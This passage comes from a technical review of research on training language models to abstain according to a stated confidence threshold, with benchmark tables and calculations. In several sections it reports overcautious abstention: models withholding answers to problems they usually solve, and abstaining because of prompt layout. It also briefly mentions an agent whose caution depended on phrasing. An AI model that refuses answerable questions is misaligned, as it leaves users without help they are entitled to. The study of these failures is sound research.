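This result is encouraging, but the test is weak. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 changes the correct decision only for questions with q between those values, and probably few of the 60 hard problems fall in that range. A model that treated every threshold above 0.90 as 0.90 would have made nearly the same decisions. The penalty that t implies grows considerably, from 9 to 19, but it reaches 99 at t = 0.99, where nobody has tested RLEC. AIME would be a poor benchmark for that test, because telling 99% accuracy from 97% takes hundreds of answered questions, and sampling the same 60 problems more often doesn't add new ones.

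Moon's two-threshold model failed at a threshold below both of its trained values. It answered 17% of the questions at t = 0.3, compared with 31% at t = 0.5, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold. The model had learned to answer every question when the prompt told it never to abstain, but it apparently didn't connect that instruction with a low threshold.

### RLEC on eight benchmarks

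In RLEC's eight test benchmarks, the science questions and the factual questions answered from memory were on subjects not seen in training. The table gives the average shortfall below t on each benchmark, in percentage points. "Ordinary" means the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards, which received the same threshold instruction for every t above 0.

| Benchmark | Forced accuracy, 30B RLEC | 4B, ordinary | 4B, RLEC | 30B, ordinary | 30B, RLEC |
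|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 78.6% | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.3% | 25.8 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | 66.6% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, science | 76.7% | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPQA | 47.1% | 17.5 | 15.7 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20.0% | 29.2 | 25.9 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 8.3% | 38.9 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 36.8 |

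The zeros for GSM8K mean little, because a model that gets more than 90% right without abstaining meets every threshold in the test. AIME is much better evidence. The 30B model could solve only about a quarter of the problems, yet its accuracy on those it answered met the target at every threshold. (The 4B model's shortfall of exactly 9.0 points on AIME probably means, as with RLCR, that it answered nothing at t = 0.9 and met the other targets.)

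On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, RLEC barely reduced the shortfall. To see how bad 38.1 points is, suppose a model answers every question at all ten thresholds and gets 4.75% right, which is the 4B model's forced accuracy. It meets the target at t = 0 and misses the other nine, so its average shortfall is

$$\frac{(0.1+0.2+\dots+0.9)-9\times0.0475}{10}=\frac{4.5-0.4275}{10}\approx0.407,$$

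or about 41 points. The trained model did less than 3 points better than this. If it gave some answers at every threshold, its accuracy on them averaged only about 8%. For the 30B model, the same calculation gives 37.5 points for ignoring the threshold, compared with the actual 36.8, and an average accuracy of about 9%.

This result is also somewhat uncertain because accuracy is counted as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that rightly stopped answering at high thresholds would also have a large shortfall. But even if the 4B model answered nothing at the three strictest thresholds, its accuracy at the others would average only about 12%.

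RLEC did improve the score, which for the 30B model was −0.309 after ordinary training and −0.132 after RLEC. Accuracy on the answered questions hardly rose, so nearly all of this gain must come from answering fewer questions, with right answers withheld almost as readily as wrong ones. Answering "I don't know" every time would still have been better, since it scores zero.

The training partly succeeded on AA-Omniscience. The 30B model's shortfall of 20.9 points implies that about 30% of its answers were right at thresholds of 0.3 and above, compared with 20% when it had to answer every question. It chose which questions to answer somewhat better, but its accuracy was still far too low for a user who asked for 80%. Keeping the penalties at full size throughout training reduced the 4B model's shortfall on AA-Omniscience from 25.9 to 17.8 points and made no difference on SimpleQA-Verified.

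The shortfall on the science questions from MMLU-Pro is close to zero, so a new subject alone does not cause failure. Low accuracy alone does not cause it either, as the AIME results show. The difference may be the source of the uncertainty. In a mathematics problem, the model can detect errors in its working, and in the altered HotpotQA questions it can detect that a paragraph is missing. An obscure fact recalled from memory provides neither clue, and RLEC's training gave the model little practice in judging such recalled facts.

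Moon's OLMo model, trained on TriviaQA questions, abstained on all 300 SimpleQA-Verified questions at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9. This earned it a score of zero, which is better than RLEC's negative scores, but it is not evidence of good judgement because the model also abstained on about 99% of the ordinary test questions at those thresholds. Moon found that the model's choices were no better than those of a rule based on which questions other models get right. The model seems to have learned which questions are hard in general, which is less useful than knowing which ones it can answer itself.

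### From mathematics to trivia

Wu and colleagues make the strongest claim about transfer. They tested their mathematics-trained models on SimpleQA (the table shows the version trained with the Brier-type reward) and concluded that they had taught a transferable "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on factual knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had used the same word for refusal after R-Tuning.

| SimpleQA | Forced accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
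|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
| After training on mathematics | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |

The rise in AUC supports part of the claim. The model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in a subject it hadn't practised, without learning any new facts. The transfer was incomplete, though, since the model's AUC was higher on hard mathematics problems, at 0.902.

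Wu and colleagues describe their model's calibration error of 0.459 as on par with leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose error was 0.451. But Gemini answered 54.5% of the questions correctly. Their model answered only 6% correctly, so it was probably stating about 50% confidence on average.

That makes the confidence nearly useless for applying a threshold. When the researchers withheld every answer with a confidence below 0.5, the model made the right choice on 54% of the questions, while always abstaining would have been right on 94%. These figures imply that the model gave between 40 and 46 wrong answers per 100 questions, and that at most 11% of its answers were correct, although the user had asked for at least 50%. Before training, the same threshold would have let through at least 80 wrong answers per 100 questions, so training roughly halved the errors.

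A stricter cut-off is unlikely to make half of the remaining answers right, because it would have to keep right answers about 16 times as often as wrong ones, and the AUC is only 0.70. Some ability to rank answers carried over, but the level of confidence, on which a stated threshold depends, did not.

The same split appears when a separate program decides which answers to show. Terven and colleagues trained a copy of their model to judge whether an answer was right, and adjusted its probabilities using held-out TriviaQA questions. They then used it unchanged on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. It ranked the answers there better than the original model's own judgement did (AUC 0.79 versus 0.65). But at t = 0.65, 46% of the answers it let through were marked wrong, compared with 16% on TriviaQA. This was partly because the grader rejected some correct answers with unusual wording. After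 the researchers re-marked a sample by hand, the average score over both test thresholds rose from −0.012 to −0.004, still slightly worse than abstaining.

Such a cut-off can be too risky or too cautious on a new dataset, depending on which dataset it was fitted on and which it is applied to. Moon fitted one on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, where at t = 0.75 the model answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than if it had abstained on all of them. A cut-off fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA.

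### From one medical exam to another

Mohamadi and colleagues report a more successful transfer. They trained fixed-penalty models on MedMCQA and tested them on MedQA, another set of medical exam questions. The two sets share no questions. A typical MedMCQA question asks for a fact in about 11 words, while a typical MedQA question describes a patient in about 114.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | MedMCQA: coverage | Accuracy among answered | MedQA: coverage | Accuracy among answered |
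|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |

Every penalized model in the table kept its accuracy above its threshold on the new exam. The models also abstained on the harder questions. The λ = 0 model, which almost never abstains, got 52.5% of all MedQA questions right, but only 36% of those on which the λ = 1 model abstained.

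But both exams covered the same subject and offered four options plus "I don't know". The λ = 0 model was also about equally accurate on both, so a model could carry over its old level of confidence without becoming overconfident. A model trained on mathematics and tested on SimpleQA does not have this advantage. Because each of these models has one built-in threshold, the test shows only that a fixed level of caution can transfer, not whether a model would still adjust to a stated threshold on the new exam.

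The λ = 1 model's coverage is a minor concern even here. It rose from 54% on MedMCQA to 76% on MedQA, although the MedQA questions were hardly easier for the λ = 0 model.

### Questions that have no right answer

Some questions are unanswerable because they rest on a false premise or have no settled answer. For these questions q is zero, so under the decision rule a model should decline them at every threshold above zero. This works only if the model's confidence drops on such questions, but *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found that confidence mostly doesn't drop on them.

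Wagner trained simple classifiers on two kinds of input from five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The inputs were the model's confidence in its answer, measured from the probabilities of the words it wrote, and its internal activity after reading the question.

The confidence measures separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.84. They were much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.67. The models' internal activity separated those questions with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. On average, the models were about as confident on unanswerable questions as on ordinary questions they got wrong. A threshold strict enough to prevent answers to the unanswerable questions would therefore also withhold many right answers.

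The near-perfect internal scores are partly an artefact. SelfAware took its two groups of questions from different sources, and a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a collection of real questions from one internet forum, some with false premises. Confidence was close to chance there, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.67 at best. The internal measures fell to between 0.69 and 0.78, still better than any measure taken from the models' output.

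When told to look out for false premises, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of them but also to 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions that scored as most suspicious on the internal measure, the model objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones.

These models had no training in following thresholds, so a model trained with RLEC might do better. RLEC's altered HotpotQA questions included some with missing supporting text, but noticing a gap in a supplied text is easier than noticing that a fluent question assumes something false. Good abstention on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of good abstention on questions with false premises, and vice versa.

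### New wordings

In models not yet trained to follow thresholds, the wording of the instruction can affect abstention far more than the threshold value. Moon put the same questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all at t = 0.75. With the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Two paraphrases gave 35% and 10%, and stating the rule as point penalties gave 24%. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate to 91%. With that line included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

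Training on one wording did not make the models reliably follow the threshold when the prompt changed. Moon's two-threshold model answered 1% of the questions at t = 0.75, but it answered 93% or more when the prompt also told it to keep its reply to a few words. The version trained at four thresholds had the same weakness. When Moon replaced the percentage with point penalties that implied thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, the two-threshold model answered between 32% and 42% of the questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty rose. It had apparently learned to abstain in response to a familiar prompt rather than to the meaning of the threshold.

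RLEC may be more robust, since it had far more training and many more thresholds, but He and colleagues did not test it with a paraphrase, a penalty in points or an extra instruction about style. Such a test would take little compute, because it needs no new training.

### Long answers, tools and conversations

No published study appears to have tested a threshold-conditioned model on long answers, with tools or over several turns of conversation.

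For long answers, it is unclear what the threshold should apply to. If an answer contains ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. At t = 0.9, the model should state every claim if the threshold applies to single claims, but decline to answer if it applies to the whole answer. The nearest experiment, by Wu and colleagues, used a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, but a program applied the threshold afterwards. Long answers are also hard to grade. Wagner could not mark the long answers to the CREPE questions by matching them against a key, and so measured only whether the models recognised false premises.

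A model with tools can also look something up to raise its chance of being right before deciding whether to answer. The closest evidence comes from agents without threshold training, whose caution depended on phrasing. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro held back from a risky action in all seven test cases when the text contained an explicit warning, but in none when the text stated the same legal restriction as a plain fact.

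In a conversation, a threshold stated in the first message would have to hold many messages later, even after the user has pressed for a guess. The only related result comes from Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle models, where repeating the identical prompt after each "I don't know" more than doubled the λ = 1 model's wrong answers. Repeating a prompt puts less pressure on a model than a user who argues.

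## Whether wrong answers fall, and how many right answers are lost

A model that answers fewer questions will usually give fewer wrong answers, even if it can't predict which of its answers are wrong. The model in the first example gets 55 of 100 questions right and 45 wrong when it must answer them all. If it instead replied "I don't know" to half of the questions, chosen at random, it would give 27.5 right answers and 22.5 wrong ones on average. Its wrong-answer rate would halve, but its accuracy on the questions it answered would still be 55%, and it would be no better at predicting which of its answers are wrong.

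### Comparing a model with a coin toss

If a model gets a share R of the questions right and a share W wrong, abstaining by coin toss shrinks both in the same proportion, so the model loses R/W right answers for each error it avoids. A model with any ability to judge its answers must lose fewer than this baseline. Its accuracy on the questions it answers must therefore rise, which happens exactly when wrong answers fall by a larger proportion than right ones.

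Abstentions raise the score only if the model loses fewer than λ right answers for each error it avoids, where λ is the error penalty. A higher score isn't proof of good judgement, because even random abstention can raise it. At a penalty of 9, the model above scores 55 − 9 × 45 = −350 points, and abstaining by coin toss raises this to −175. Most of RLEC's gain on SimpleQA-Verified was of this kind, since its accuracy there hardly changed.

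Of the two models that Jha and colleagues trained on medical exam questions, only Qwen clearly abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong. When Granite began to abstain on 7% of the questions, its right answers fell from 49.1% to 46.4% of all questions and its wrong answers from 50.8% to 46.4%. Random abstention would have left about 45.7% right and 47.2% wrong, a difference of less than one question on a test of about 100. At the highest reward for abstaining, Qwen got 48.0% right and 10.3% wrong, whereas random abstention at the same rate would have left about 35% right and 23% wrong.

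### Reinforced Hesitation on MATH

Mohamadi and colleagues trained fixed-penalty models on competition mathematics and sampled 16 answers to each of 2,538 problems, which allows a more precise comparison. The last two columns of the table show what would remain if the λ = 0 model abstained at random until its coverage matched that of each of the other models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy among answered questions | Random abstention: right | Wrong |
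|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | – | – |
| λ = 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 83.1% | 10.7% |
| λ = 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 81.3% | 10.5% |
| λ = 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 77.1% | 10.0% |
| λ = 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 58.1% | 7.5% |

The λ = 1 model loses about one right answer for every six errors it avoids, while the λ = 10 model loses about three for every error it avoids. Abstaining at random would lose nearly eight right answers per error avoided, so even the λ = 10 model, the most cautious, abstains more selectively than chance.

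The trade-offs between neighbouring models are less favourable. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 loses 19 right answers per 100 problems and avoids 2.5 wrong ones, or 7.6 right answers lost per error avoided. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses 10 points, but not if it loses 5. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 2 loses about nine right answers per error avoided, which is a bad trade at a penalty of 2, although the two models' wrong-answer rates are so close that chance in training could explain this result.

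Part of the improvement at λ = 1 comes from better formatting rather than abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues count badly formatted replies as wrong, and these fell from 1.6% to 0.2% of all replies. Excluding them, wrong answers fell by 3.8 percentage points instead of 5.2, so the model avoided between four and five errors for each right answer lost. Some right answers are also marked wrong because of their notation, but this affects about 1.2% of replies from both models and so barely changes the comparison.

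The researchers also checked whether the models abstained on the right problems. For each model, they took the problems on which it abstained in at least half of its 16 attempts and looked up how often the λ = 0 model got them right. The λ = 1 model abstained on 154 problems, and the λ = 0 model got 33.6% of its attempts at those right, compared with 88.5% overall. The λ = 10 model abstained on 878 problems, and the λ = 0 model was right on those 75.2% of the time, so about three in four of the answers the λ = 10 model withheld would probably have been correct. Abstaining on these problems as a group was still right at a penalty of 10, because answering them would have lost about 1.7 points per problem.

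### RLEC on AIME

With a threshold-conditioned model, the user can raise the threshold t and see how many wrong and right answers each increase removes. In the fine-grained AIME test by He and colleagues, raising t at low thresholds removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones. As t rose further, wrong answers kept falling faster than right ones.

AIME is so hard that even random abstention would remove more wrong answers than right ones. The 30-billion-parameter model got 27.3% of the AIME 2024 problems right when it had to answer, so abstaining at random would remove about 2.7 wrong answers for each right one. Accuracy among answered questions is therefore better evidence. That accuracy met the stated threshold even at t = 0.9, whereas random abstention would have left it at 27%.

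RLEC scored 0.091 on He and colleagues' scale, about 60% of the score for perfect judgement. A model that solved the same problems but knew exactly which answers were right would score 0.273 × 0.55 = 0.150, where 0.55 is the average of 1 − t over the ten test thresholds. Always abstaining would score 0.

### Answering better or abstaining better

Training can reduce wrong answers by making a model abstain or by making it answer correctly, and comparing the trained model with an untrained one mixes these two effects. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates them. Suppose a model originally gets 45 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it corrects a net 5 of these and abstains on 40 questions, 30 of which it would originally have got wrong. That leaves 45 − 5 − 30 = 10 errors among 60 answers. The net 5 corrections measure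 better answering, and the share of abstentions that replaced an error, 30 out of 40, measures better abstaining.

They applied this to TruthRL's training method on three models and three sets of factual questions. They compared the trained models with the same models before TruthRL training, using a program to withhold the earlier models' least certain answers until they answered the same share of questions as the trained models. The program measured certainty by sampling ten more answers and checking how far they agreed in meaning. On average, 84.6% of the answers that the program withheld were wrong, against 84.3% for TruthRL. The models trained with TruthRL had learned to abstain well, but no better than the program did without that training. They still made about 5 fewer errors per 100 answers given, because they had become better at answering the questions.

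Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and added a filter afterwards, this time a small classifier based on the model's internal activity. At equal coverage, the error rate among answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. Nearly all of the average difference came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models. The experiment didn't include a threshold-conditioned model, but it sets a standard for one. Such a model would have to make fewer errors than an equally well-trained model with a good filter at the same coverage.

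A better filter can also release more right answers. On TriviaQA, the separate answer-checker that Terven and colleagues trained had higher average coverage than a filter that used the original model's own judgement (30.9% against 20.2%) and a lower error rate among its answers (14.5% against 23.0%). By those figures, it released about 11 more right answers per 100 questions and no more wrong ones. Most of the extra answers came at t = 0.85, where the original model's filter released only two answers out of 2,000.

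The same checker still passed the random-abstention test on NQ-Open, although it scored slightly worse there than always abstaining. It answered 9.5% of the questions and got 57% of those right, while the original model, given the threshold in its prompt, answered 57.1% and got 26% right.

### Asking again

All these figures count one reply per question. A user who gets "I don't know" may ask again, and because models sample their words with some randomness, the next reply may be an answer.

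Mohamadi and colleagues call this self-cascading. In their Knights and Knaves experiment, asking the λ = 1 model up to 64 times cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5% and raised wrong answers from 3% to 7%. About 79% of the additional answers were right, compared with 96% of the answers on the first attempt.

Whether asking again improves the score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. It raises the score from about 75 to 86 points per 100 puzzles at a penalty of 1, but lowers it from about 48 to 23 at a penalty of 10. The two policies score the same at a penalty of just under 4, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.79. A user who keeps asking is in effect lowering the threshold, probably without meaning to.

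The result also means that the model could solve many of the puzzles it first abstained on. There were fewer right answers to recover on MATH, where up to 16 attempts raised the λ = 1 model's share of right answers from 87.6% to 90.3%.

### Abstaining on problems the model can solve

A high penalty can suppress many correct answers, as it did on five puzzles that Mohamadi and colleagues picked out as extreme cases. The λ = 10 model should answer when its chance of being right is above 91%. The λ = 0 model solved three of the puzzles in 98% to 100% of its attempts, so the λ = 10 model should have answered them, but it abstained between 69% and 78% of the time. The λ = 0 model solved the other two 86% and 88% of the time, so the λ = 10 model followed the rule when it abstained on them every time.

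The λ = 1 model can also be too cautious. It abstained in 53% of its attempts at another puzzle, even though its threshold is only 50% and the λ = 0 model solved that puzzle 84% of the time. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

The models' explanations for abstaining were much the same whether the abstention avoided an error or withheld an answer that a less cautious model usually got right. A user therefore can't tell from the wording whether asking again is worthwhile. In most of the abstentions that the researchers read, the reason given was time or effort, as noted earlier. In another 23% it was that the puzzle was too hard, in 14% that the reasoning had reached a dead end, and in 5% that there were too many cases to check.

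Mohamadi and colleagues also report that phrases such as "I'm stuck" never appear in the output of the model with no penalty (λ = 0), but in their own example of a hard puzzle, that model wrote "I think I'm stuck here" and then gave a wrong answer. With λ = 1, wrong answers on that puzzle fell from 48% to 8% of attempts, and the model abstained on 70%. The penalty seems to have changed what the model does after getting stuck more than its ability to recognize that it is stuck.

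### Abstention that comes from the prompt

Whether a model abstains can depend on the layout of the question as well as on the model's doubt. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on logic problems that ask whether a conclusion is true or false. They used only problems with a definite answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy over all questions fell by 19.8 percentage points.

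The models chose the third option almost as often when it was labeled "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and one wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers removed the option and asked the same questions again, the models got about 66% of them right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models abstained because of a bias, not because they were unable to answer.

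Their figures support a milder conclusion. A coin toss gets half of all true-or-false questions right, so a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score 66%. The models also did better than random abstention. Averaged over the three models and two sets of problems, right answers fell from about 79% to 59% of all questions and wrong ones from about 21% to 6%, so accuracy among answered questions rose from 79% to 91%. The models lost about 1.3 right answers for each error they avoided, while random abstention would have lost 3.8.

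The models were therefore abstaining on the harder questions. The prompt determined how much they abstained, since no stated threshold or penalty called for that amount. In these datasets, "Unknown" is also the correct answer to some other problems, where the facts don't settle the conclusion, so a model that chooses it may be making a logical error rather than expressing uncertainty. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the reason given in at least 94.6% of cases was that the question was unanswerable.

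The effect was small on four-option multiple-choice questions and weaker in larger Gemma models. But it is a reason to test threshold-trained models with and without an explicit option to abstain, because the option, rather than the training, might cause a fall in wrong answers.

### Passing the question on

Abstention adds no knowledge and leaves the user without an answer, but a reliable "I don't know" shows which questions need someone else's attention. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by passing each MATH problem from the most cautious model to less cautious ones until one of them answered.

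| Models asked, in order | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1.00 |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 1.46 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 |

The chain of four models answers as many problems correctly as the λ = 0 model alone, with about 40% fewer wrong answers. Adding the λ = 0 model to the end of the chain produces 1.4 more right answers and 3.1 more wrong ones per 100 problems, so abstaining was the better choice on the problems where all four models abstained.

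But the chain of four adds only 0.9 right answers and 0.6 wrong ones compared with the single λ = 1 model, and it requires four training runs. Asking the λ = 0 model 16 times and taking the most common answer gave more right answers (91.1%) and fewer wrong ones (8.9%) than the full chain, but took about ten times as many queries.

These gains are small because every model in the chain was trained from the same starting model, so their knowledge largely overlaps. The reply to the objection is stronger when the problems go to someone with more knowledge. Suppose an expert correctly answers every problem that a model passes on. With the λ = 1 model, the expert would see 6% of the problems, and 6.3% of the final answers would be wrong, compared with 10.7% if the model had passed on the same number of problems at random. With the λ = 10 model, only 2.8% of the final answers would be wrong, but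 the expert would have to answer a third of the problems.

### Longer tasks and deployed models

Nearly all these measurements come from short questions with an answer key. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents that search for information before answering. A low wrong-answer rate could be especially misleading here, because a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing made an agent trained from scratch refuse 99.9% of the questions, so it could give almost no answers, wrong or right. Fine-tuning on examples of refusal had the opposite problem, and refusal rates stayed at around 10% to 13%.

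*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of linked facts, compares models' descriptions of people, places and other entities with reference descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave matching descriptions for 38.8% of the entities, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more. Llama's extra abstentions evidently didn't lose it any right answers relative to Gemma. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, but we can't tell how many of those they could have answered correctly without knowing their accuracy when forced to answer.

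The figures for newer models have the same gap. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports a hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience that leaves out right answers. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either gets wrong or declines. According to arrowtsx.dev's June 2026 blog post *Bigger models are not the way*, the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. Random abstention also lowers this rate, and would take the coin-tossing model at the start of this section from 100% to 31%.

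A low hallucination rate means more if the model also gets many questions right. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% on a version of the benchmark updated in November, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the rate's definition is unchanged, the model answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly, and at least 95% of the answers it gave were right. A model that abstained at random could match that only if it got 95% of these difficult questions right when forced to answer. This is strong evidence that a leading model can abstain selectively, though it doesn't show how Google trained the model or whether a stated threshold would change its behaviour.

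To count the right answers a model loses by abstaining, researchers must ask it the same questions again and tell it to guess. Kalai and colleagues ran this test on SimpleQA and found that GPT-5-mini's usual abstentions prevented about ten errors for every right answer lost.

Evidence from everyday use is much cruder. Voss cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. Lawyers' use of AI may have grown just as fast, and the tracker doesn't count correct citations, so we can't tell from these numbers whether models have become more or less likely to invent citations.
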